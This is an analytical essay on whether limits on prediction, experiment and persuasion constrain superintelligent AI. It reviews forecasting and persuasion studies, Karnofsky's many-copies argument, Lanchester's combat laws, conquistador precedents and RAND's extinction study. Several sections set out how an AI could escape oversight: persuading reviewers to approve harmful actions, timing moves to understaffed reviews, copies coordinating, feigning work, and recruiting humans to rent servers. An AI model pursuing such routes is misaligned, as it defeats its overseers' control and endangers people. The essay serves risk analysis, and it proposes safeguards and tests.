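This applies to the worst cases, which people may rarely meet. Most of the 60 sites may be obviously unsuitable, and the company may be happy with a plan that costs one percent more than the best. Delivery firms plan their routes every morning, even though finding the shortest route through many stops is NP-hard. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, one commenter on Heninger's essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* warned against inferring from the hardness of NP problems that AI can't be dangerous. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to the theorem, often cited against containment, that no procedure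 can judge the safety of every possible program.

Cryptographers deliberately create problems whose ordinary cases are hard. A 128-bit secret key has so many possible values that a machine trying a billion billion per second would need over ten trillion years to try them all. Unless the cipher has a weakness, greater intelligence does not help in guessing the key, though it may help someone persuade the employee who holds the key to hand it over.

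### Knowledge that has to wait

An example from medicine supports Kelly's complaint about "thinkism". It comes from a commenter in the *pinball* discussion who was arguing for the other side. People can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A designer who worked a million times faster would save just under two days. The rest of the time is spent growing cells, filling vials and waiting to see how volunteers respond.

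Running more experiments at once helps only up to a point. If researchers want to know whether a drug causes cancer after ten years, a thousand simultaneous trials will still take ten years. Similarly, a government that wants to know how a pension reform changes when people retire has to wait for them to retire, or rely on an estimate.

The forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that even a system better than people at every task would make errors, because it would need practical experience. Its writer thinks that most theory comes from people trying things and recording what happened. A system attempting something radically new has no such records to draw on, so it has to learn partly by failing. A system can also be better than every human and still be wrong, just as the best surgeon in the world still loses patients, partly because she takes the hardest cases.

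The writer does not find this reassuring. A superintelligent system could defeat people on purpose, or kill them by accident in some advanced physics experiment. One commenter pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and that such mistakes do not help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. Errors help the weaker side only if it can notice them and act in time. The writer does not expect people to recognise a superintelligence's errors at all. That seems too strong, since people can see that a bridge has collapsed without understanding its design, but by then it may be too late to intervene.

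Others think trial and error is less important. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that a sufficiently capable reasoner could learn to act in a new domain from knowledge of its structure alone. A commenter on the post about mistakes suggests how this might work. The system would fit a simulation of atoms to experimental data, use it to build a simpler model of molecules, and continue through cells and people up to the whole world. A simulation made of millions of identical parts may need surprisingly little data, because every part follows the same rules.

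Simulation replaces some experiments. Car makers can crash a design many times on a computer before they crash a real car. But the commenter's proposal requires a good simple model at every level. Heninger and Johnson point out that if a single neuron behaves chaotically, there may be no simple model of it that is good enough. The simulation would then have to include the proteins inside the neuron, and perhaps the atoms inside the proteins. This would need far more computing power, and the errors would still grow. So simulation can replace experiments on bridges more easily than experiments on the long-term behaviour of bodies or societies. It can also eliminate bad drugs before a trial starts, but researchers still have to test the remaining drugs on patients.

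The need for experiments may also slow harmful projects less than useful ones. Much of the work on a vaccine goes into making sure it is safe, and a system with harmful aims could skip that part, though not all of the work. In the pinball discussion, another commenter doubted that an AI could design a virus capable of killing everyone without a lot of laboratory work.

### Control without long-range prediction

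After his calculation, Heninger makes the stronger claim that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Professional pinball players seem to refute this. A reviewer in the *pinball* discussion repeats a remark by the writer Gwern that these players can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired.

The twelve-bounce limit applies to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone. If a machine could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and correct its path after every bounce, the error would grow only to about half a millimetre between corrections. By the same formula, the machine could predict about three bounces ahead, and it needs to predict only one. It could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely with measurements a million times coarser than the width of an atom. Control depends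 on whether the prediction horizon is longer than the delay before the next correction.

Engineers use this principle in tokamaks, the machines that hold extremely hot plasma for fusion research. Nobody can predict the plasma's motion far ahead, but fast control systems adjust the magnetic field before small disturbances become large. One commenter says that a controller can make up for poor predictions by reacting quickly or by having more force available.

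This is a good answer to Heninger's claim about strategy, but only if the controller has sensors that tell it what is happening and some way to act in time. A tokamak has magnets all around the plasma, while no AI system has comparable means of acting on a national economy. If people cut the system's connections, it can no longer make corrections and is again like a player watching the ball. A plan that depends on constant corrections also gives people more chances to notice it. Feedback therefore does much more to offset the limits on prediction for a system that already has extensive access than for one that people have kept isolated.

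A capable agent can also avoid the parts of the world that it can't predict. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and keep sending it up the same ramp, because they know where it will come down. His critics add that somebody who cared only about the score could open the back of the machine. A commenter argues that a government that can't predict or steer hurricanes can still reduce the damage by changing taxes and insurance decades in advance, so that fewer people build on the coast. Palmer explains that forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and relief agencies send supplies when enough of the forecasts predict a disaster.

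Opponents can sometimes make a predictable situation less predictable. Heninger guesses that pinball designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos. Similarly, a bank can choose which payments to inspect by random draw, so that a thief cannot predict which ones will be checked. Even a superintelligence could not predict a fair draw if it could neither observe nor tamper with the device that produces it. Without those conditions it might, because some events seem random only to observers who lack information. A coin toss is random to a person, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to see how the coin will land. Irreducible error is the error that would remain for any predictor, and its size is hard to estimate in human affairs, including political forecasting.

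### How high the ceiling may be

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a limit on intelligence can exist but be too high to matter in practice. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that gives humanity about four million bits of data. The data arrive as pictures, and people have ten years to study each one before the next. They work out the physics of the aliens' universe from very little evidence. Although the whole process seems to the aliens to take only three days, humanity eventually takes over their world before they notice anything.

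Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data. On average, one additional bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Even so, twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one possibility from a million, and human scientists rarely come close to that efficiency. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound is near the scale they are used to. He gives the example of a supernova, whose energy is bounded but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

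Yudkowsky's most famous example goes too far in one respect. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a reply by a computational physicist, calls this wrong or at least misleading. Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be one hypothesis among others, which is easier to defend than saying the system would know it was true. Einstein's theory and Newton's predict almost exactly the same motion for a falling apple, and no webcam could measure the difference. To choose between them, any reasoner, however good, needs an observation on which they disagree, such as the positions of stars near the eclipsed sun, which astronomers photographed in 1919 to test Einstein's theory.

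At the end of the story, the humans also rely on more than inference. They learn from the aliens' physics papers and experiments, then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials. They succeed because they think enormously faster than the aliens and because the aliens have given them internet access.

In the game of Go, the ceiling on skill turned out to be well above human level. A commenter in the *pinball* discussion notes that a program may be unable to predict with certainty which of two professionals will win, and still learn to beat them both. Another replies that even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Both are right: imperfect prediction need not keep a system near human level, but even unlimited skill cannot overcome every disadvantage.

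The limits on prediction, computation and experiment rule out omniscience and omnipotence, because no reasoner can foresee everything and some goals require knowledge that nobody can obtain in time. These limits give little indication of whether people could keep control, since people are subject to them too and usually reach them sooner. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that even moderately superhuman systems could defeat humanity because people would respond so incompetently. In the Go player's terms, it matters how many extra stones people have, and one commenter complains that people are giving theirs to the AI. We can't work out from chaos theory or the theory of computation how many they would need to keep.

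## Two predicted ceilings tested: forecasting and persuasion

Nobody can calculate the irreducible error in human affairs, but researchers can check whether AI systems stop improving once they match the best people. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance plays a large part in both tasks, and that trained people already come close to the lowest achievable error.

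Forecasting and persuasion would both help a system escape oversight. An engineer who can see exactly what a system is doing may still let it continue if it convinces her that an alarming command is routine. A system that forecasts well could work out when the review team will be short of staff, or how a board will react to a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

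### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives a president an 80 percent chance of re-election:

- If she wins, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If she loses, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. If the president's chance of winning really is 80 percent, given everything anyone could know beforehand, a perfect forecaster will say 80 percent. Over many such elections, that forecaster will still average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is the irreducible error. In real elections we see only who won, so we can't tell whether a forecaster with a score of 0.16 was perfect or missed something.

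### AI against the best forecasters

Superforecasters are the people with the best records at predicting events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict whether events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. If the leading system,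 from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time.

The test has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of one-off events, so they are closer to the kind of forecasting Narayanan and Kapoor meant. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

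There are good reasons to be careful with this result. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to compare people and machines that answered different questions, adjusting statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment provides superforecasts to clients and has an interest in the answer, but the institute admits that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the test includes only yes-or-no questions and leaves out the benefits of superforecasters working in teams, which matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

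In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores on the market questions in August and compared them with the market price that each forecaster was given with the question. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the best people, so matching them on these questions is weak evidence of skill.

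Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a more direct contest between January and April 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of leading AI systems into another, and gave both teams the same 99 questions. The AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the contest did not establish which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03 and lost clearly. Scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system in the 2026 contest.

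In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

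The Cup was a public competition, and its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the number of questions at about fifty per season, which leaves a lot of room for luck. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The Cup also covers only four months, so it provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

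The forecasting prediction is weakened but not refuted. It said that AI systems would not meaningfully overtake trained people, and so far they have roughly caught up. Also, none of the comparisons was limited to geopolitics, and the Metaculus questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver. A better test would give teams of superforecasters with simple tools the same geopolitical questions as the AI systems at the same time, and it would use more questions. The uncertainty in the Metaculus contest was about 3.6 points either way, and halving it would take about 400 questions, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecasts this autumn, so comparisons should at least no longer have to rely on the 2024 baseline.

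### Whether the ceiling is at the human level

Parity today could mean that AI systems have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that they are passing through the human level on the way up. Alexander, whose argument from evolution favours the second explanation, accepts in the AI Futures Project reply that some forecasting error is unavoidable. But he compares assuming that the best human forecasters are at the limit to learning that the fastest runner can reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

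Alexander also points to the history of forecasting. An observer in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting skill at professional pundits, one in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and one in 2020 at teams of superforecasters without tools. Better methods passed each limit. He concedes that the remaining room for improvement may be small, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

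Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, that people improve along with their tools, answers the point about evolution, but it could also make the prediction impossible to test. If a team may use the best AI forecaster as a tool, it can copy the AI's answer and never do worse. The prediction is testable only because it specifies simple tools, and forecasters already use much more advanced ones. A forecaster who works at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats its system as another professional forecaster.

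Slowness may be the human limitation that matters most in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed irrelevant to most tasks, but the forecaster at Telling the Future calls it AI's main advantage in forecasting. He says that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question about an Ethiopian election, an AI system read the official results in Amharic. People were perhaps close to the limit of what they could predict from the documents they had time to read, but they could have predicted better if they had been able to read more.

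There is also some evidence that market prices are not the limit of forecasting accuracy. The Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That would be very hard if prices were already as accurate as anyone could make them. But this was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and we hear less about traders who lost money.

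Doing well on standard forecasting questions also isn't enough for a system to out-plan its overseers. Planning depends on conditional forecasts, such as whether anyone will look for a file if the system hides it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Scott Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, though they expected it to improve gradually.

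### AI against debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were writing to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

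The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions on average, beyond any change in the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
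|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance. The best estimate for any individual debater was still four points below the AI average.

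The AI normally answered within a second and wrote about 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims.

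This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Per word, the best debaters were as persuasive as the AI, so people may be near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be with 50 words and a minute and a half. But the AI doesn't face those limits in real conversations. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Debaters who could paste in prepared answers might close some of the gap, and so might debaters who could speak, since all the conversations were in writing.

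Given this result, one simple precaution is for a company to limit how much a system may write when it asks for approval, and to give the reviewer time to check each claim. Even then, the system would be as persuasive as an elite debater.

### Whether giving to charity counts

Participants gave up nothing by changing their opinions in these ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interest. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing that prediction. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

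The donors ended up with less money, so in a narrow sense they acted against their interest. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test in their essay. An earlier evaluation had a model try to get people to give up a £20 bonus, and they objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily. The objection is sound, since the same fundraising firm had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, without AI. Someone who gives 21 pence more after hearing what it will buy may be glad to have done so.

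A better sign that people have acted against their interest is that they would object if they understood what had happened, as a fraud victim would. Most of these donors probably would not object. They also gave up only a few pence, which is weak evidence of whether anyone could be persuaded to risk their job.

The persuasion prediction, as worded, is therefore untested, but the evidence counts against the reasoning behind it, at least for written persuasion. If trained people were already near the limit, world-class debaters should not have lost by such a margin on topics they chose themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that slow typing is one of the minor human limitations for which they wanted to allow some slack. But they never specified how much, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, more than half of what the debaters achieved.

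The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections, where a campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote, but much less so about oversight, because a reviewer who is persuaded only briefly can still approve an irreversible action.

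### An experiment that would decide it

To test the prediction, researchers would have to try to persuade trained overseers to approve something harmful, and the overseers would have to lose something by approving it. The researchers could hire people who approve payments for a living, have them review fake payments, and give each of them a written rule and a real £200 bonus. They would tell the participants that anyone who approves a payment that breaks the rule loses the bonus. An AI would try to talk some of the participants into approving a forbidden payment, and expert human persuaders with prepared material would try the same with others.

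The overseers would also need to see legitimate requests, because otherwise someone could pass the test by refusing everything, which would make them useless as an overseer. A third group could hear a second AI argue against approval, to test whether opposing arguments protect them.

Such an experiment is affordable. If human persuaders succeeded with 5 percent of overseers and the AI with 10 percent, about 430 people in each group would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also let the persuader try more than once, because a system that succeeds only 1 percent of the time would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approval from a hundred overseers who decide independently.

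## How much advantage would be enough to escape human control

An AI system with many limits could still escape human control if it had a large enough advantage over whoever was trying to control it.

The largest such advantage is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an actor has one depends on its situation, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains. A country with railways and machine guns might have conquered the world in the year 1000, but it would lose to any large modern army.

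The usual historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. That lead may not have been decisive, since the bombs were few and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory and much of its army. The Americans never tested whether it was. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what restrains people from exploiting such a lead would not restrain an artificial system. For example, few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a system that cared only about its average winnings would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even.

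An AI could also cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example by destroying civilisation and itself along with it. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) therefore proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society.

An AI system could cross three different thresholds, and each requires a different advantage:

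- **Escaping correction.** The system keeps acting although its operators want to change or stop it. It needs an advantage over those operators and anyone who helps them.
- **Taking power.** The system, or people who depend on it, can impose decisions on governments and armies. It needs enough resources and cooperation to overcome organised opposition.
- **Causing extinction.** Nobody survives anywhere. The system needs some way to reach everyone, and must keep working after the people who maintain its power supply are dead.

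### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even AI systems no cleverer than people could take power. He set out the argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person could do from a computer.
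2. Training the system takes far more computation than running it, so its owner can run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies earn money and do research, which makes it possible to run still more copies.
4. The copies coordinate against humanity.
5. They secure servers and property that people can't shut down.
6. They could therefore defeat humanity.

None of these steps requires genius. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that a population of skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours and growing rapidly, was trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about AI systems without bodies for the same reason.

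He estimates the number of copies by dividing the computation used for training by the computation needed to run one copy. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations and that one copy working at human speed needs 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. It could instead run 317 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a person, it could run 32 million of them for a year.

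The division is correct, but the inputs look less certain than they did in 2022. A million chips that each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a leading AI chip today, would take about 32 years to do 10³⁰. Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036, and he noted that the numbers would be larger for a later date, which also means they would be smaller for an earlier one. If someone trained a human-level system with 10²⁷ operations, the same amount of computation would run only about 317,000 copies for a year. That is the size of a large company's workforce, far too few to match humanity in numbers, but enough for a very large AI research laboratory, which could begin the growth in step 3. The computation needed to run each copy is also a guess, and if it were ten times as much, there would be a tenth as many copies.

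With present hardware, a huge population of AI systems could not hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, as Karnofsky also suggests it might. At about a kilowatt per chip, 317 million copies would use about 32 gigawatts, close to the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Ten thousand copies would be easier to hide, because they would need only about a thousand chips and a megawatt, which companies routinely rent.

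The argument depends most heavily on step 4, which Karnofsky asks readers to grant. If 300 million copies do what their users want and a million do not, people have by far the larger force. Some people hope for a balance of power among AI systems, but Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That holds only if the AIs side with one another. Copies of one model would probably share any wrong aim that training had given it. Models from competing companies have less reason to agree, though they might still make a deal. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that the systems could coordinate simply by emailing one another, which seems less fanciful now that a group of OpenAI's agents has attacked Hugging Face.

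He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may stay quiet until they see a chance to win together. The copies could avoid shutdown, for example, by recruiting people to rent servers for them, which relies on human help, or by pretending to still do their jobs, which relies on people not noticing.

Running only a few AI systems would not necessarily be safer. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If most computers stood idle or did undemanding work, a single escaped system would have plenty of room to copy itself, with few other AIs competing for the space. So a government that limited the number of AI systems would also have to guard the hardware.

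### What numbers are worth in a fight

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed a simple model of combat that shows why copying might matter more than cleverness. The model is only an illustration, since nobody knows what a conflict with AI systems would look like.

Suppose one side has A units and the other has B. Each of the A units knocks out α enemies a day, and each of the B units knocks out β. If every unit can shoot at any enemy, the losses are:

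dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

During the battle, αA² and βB² fall at the same rate, 2αβAB, so the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger value wins. Under this square law, a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If units can fight only one opponent at a time, like soldiers with spears in a narrow pass, the linear law applies instead, and strength is quality multiplied by the number of units.

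The table shows how much better each unit of a smaller force has to be for an even fight.

| Size of the smaller force compared with the larger | Quality needed under the square law | Quality needed under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| One tenth | 100 times | 10 times |
| One half | 4 times | 2 times |
| Equal | Equal | Equal |

Real advantages in quality have been much smaller than 10,000. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 report from the American research institute RAND, applies the square law to German jet fighters in 1945. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, these jets were about nine times as lethal as American propeller planes, but three times as many propeller planes would have cancelled that advantage. RAND's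 analysts suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

By this model, one brilliant machine would have almost no chance against a well-armed world, but copying could change that. A force that starts at one hundredth of its opponent's size would overtake it after seven doublings, and from then on would need no advantage in quality. If it doubled every month, this would take seven months, and people cannot reproduce nearly that fast. But people can also copy AI systems, and those that stay loyal would add to the human side. Copies also need hardware, so a million new copies of a drone's control program would be of little use without a factory to build the drones.

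Neither law describes a cyberattack well. A single attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can attack every machine that has it. Without a flaw, even a million attackers cannot wear a machine down as soldiers wear down an army. Having more attackers does help in the search for flaws, but defenders can run the same search and repair what they find. ScienceBlog reports that RAND's analysts think AI could eventually shift the balance towards defence by removing flaws before anyone installs the software. The analysts also warn that an intruder who takes over an AI security monitor may gain access to the whole network.

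The model fits political conflict even less well, because people can change sides. When a regiment defects, one army shrinks and the other grows by the same amount, without any fighting. Most of the population may take no part. A system that could win over a few hundred generals, ministers and company directors might therefore not need large numbers or better weapons.

### Conquerors who found allies

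In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the claim that anyone who wants to take over the world must first become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He gives three historical examples of small forces taking over large societies: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers.

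Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. Steel armour and gunpowder helped, but the Spaniards could still be killed and their ammunition was limited. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He attributes much of the result to strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had practised in earlier conquests. He thinks an AI system would need only a similar advantage over its opponents. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

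Diplomacy mattered a great deal in the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly one percent of his army. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Had the Spaniards fought alone against 80,000, the square law would have required each of them to be worth 6,400 Aztec warriors. Cortés needed a far smaller advantage because the Tlaxcalans and other peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

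Disease is the main objection to Kokotajlo's account. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico before the final assault, and the historian Alfred Crosby gave Old World diseases a central place in the conquest. Critics argue that a society that has lost most of its people, including its commanders, may no longer function. Kokotajlo replies that even a 90 percent loss of strength would have left the Spaniards heavily outnumbered, and that disease did not help Afonso. For a time he added that his conclusion might hold only in periods of chaos. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says reading history books has not changed his overall opinion.

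The reply about Afonso is weak because capturing ports is much easier than ruling an empire. Bengal is a better example. The East India Company won control there after the battle of Plassey in 1757, without an epidemic destroying Bengal first. Mir Jafar, who commanded the opposing army, had agreed to betray his ruler. As in Mexico, the smaller side won with the help of local people who expected to benefit.

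These cases show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else. We can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose famous successes. Japan in the 1850s also faced foreigners with much better weapons, but it kept its independence and caught up. Its leaders already knew what Western powers had done to China, while the Aztecs had never seen Europeans before. Unlike the Aztecs, people today have had warning of a possible takeover and can inspect and test an AI system before deploying it. They also supply its chips and electricity. But knowing that the Spaniards were dangerous did not help the Tlaxcalans, who still judged the Aztecs to be the worse enemy. Governments and companies may likewise judge their competitors to be a worse threat than AI.

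### Why the survival of rats is limited comfort

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence might be unable to eliminate humanity, because humans have not been able to eliminate rats or mosquitoes, despite being far more intelligent and spending enormous sums on killing them.

The analogy does show that exterminating a species can be much harder than winning every encounter with it. A rat hardly ever defeats a person, but rats breed quickly, eat almost anything and live in places people don't look. During the twentieth century, health authorities rid much of Latin America of the mosquito that spreads yellow fever, but it returned when they relaxed their efforts.

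Like rats, humans live almost everywhere and adapt well, but they reproduce slowly, and most of them depend on farms, power stations and transport. Large numbers do not guarantee survival either. North America once had billions of passenger pigeons, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. The hunters who killed them wanted meat and money, and did not set out to exterminate the species. People have also eradicated rats from some islands, so rats survive elsewhere partly because killing the last one is rarely worth the effort.

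More importantly, the analogy is about survival, and rats have no control over what people do. They can't stop a city from draining the marsh where they live. If humans stood in the same relation to AI systems, they would survive but would have lost all control.

### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

A RAND team examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team assumed that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out, and tried to disprove this. Its hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a catastrophe or the collapse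 of society as extinction.

RAND researchers considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A pandemic that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer, one of the researchers, thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports that the researchers could not determine whether this was likely, but did not rule it out. They considered extreme deliberate heating a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what part AI would play in it.

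In each case the AI would need four things: the goal of causing human extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The fourth would be a serious obstacle today, because data centres would fail once nobody was left to run the power grid, but this depends on the state of robotics. In a separate paper, RAND warns that hostile AI systems may one day be able to take control of millions of robots with just a software update, and argues that properly applying existing security practices could reduce this risk.

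The study gives good reason to think that extinction would be very difficult, but it doesn't give a probability, because a search for one possible scenario can't show how likely that scenario is. It also can't cover methods that nobody has thought of, although a pessimist who relies on unknown methods comes close to assuming omnipotence again. The requirement of a deliberate objective applies to the scenarios the team studied and may not apply to others. Bostrom's paperclip machine kills people to use their atoms, just as hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon by killing the birds for sale.

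A more important objection, made in Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that an AI that had already taken control could cause extinction much more easily and would be in no hurry. This answers part of RAND's case, because such an AI would no longer need to hide its actions and could spend decades building robots to replace its maintainers. But the reply depends on the AI being able to gain power in the first place. RAND's study did not examine that question, so its results are compatible with a world in which nearly everyone survives but no one can overrule the machines.

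### Escape without conquest

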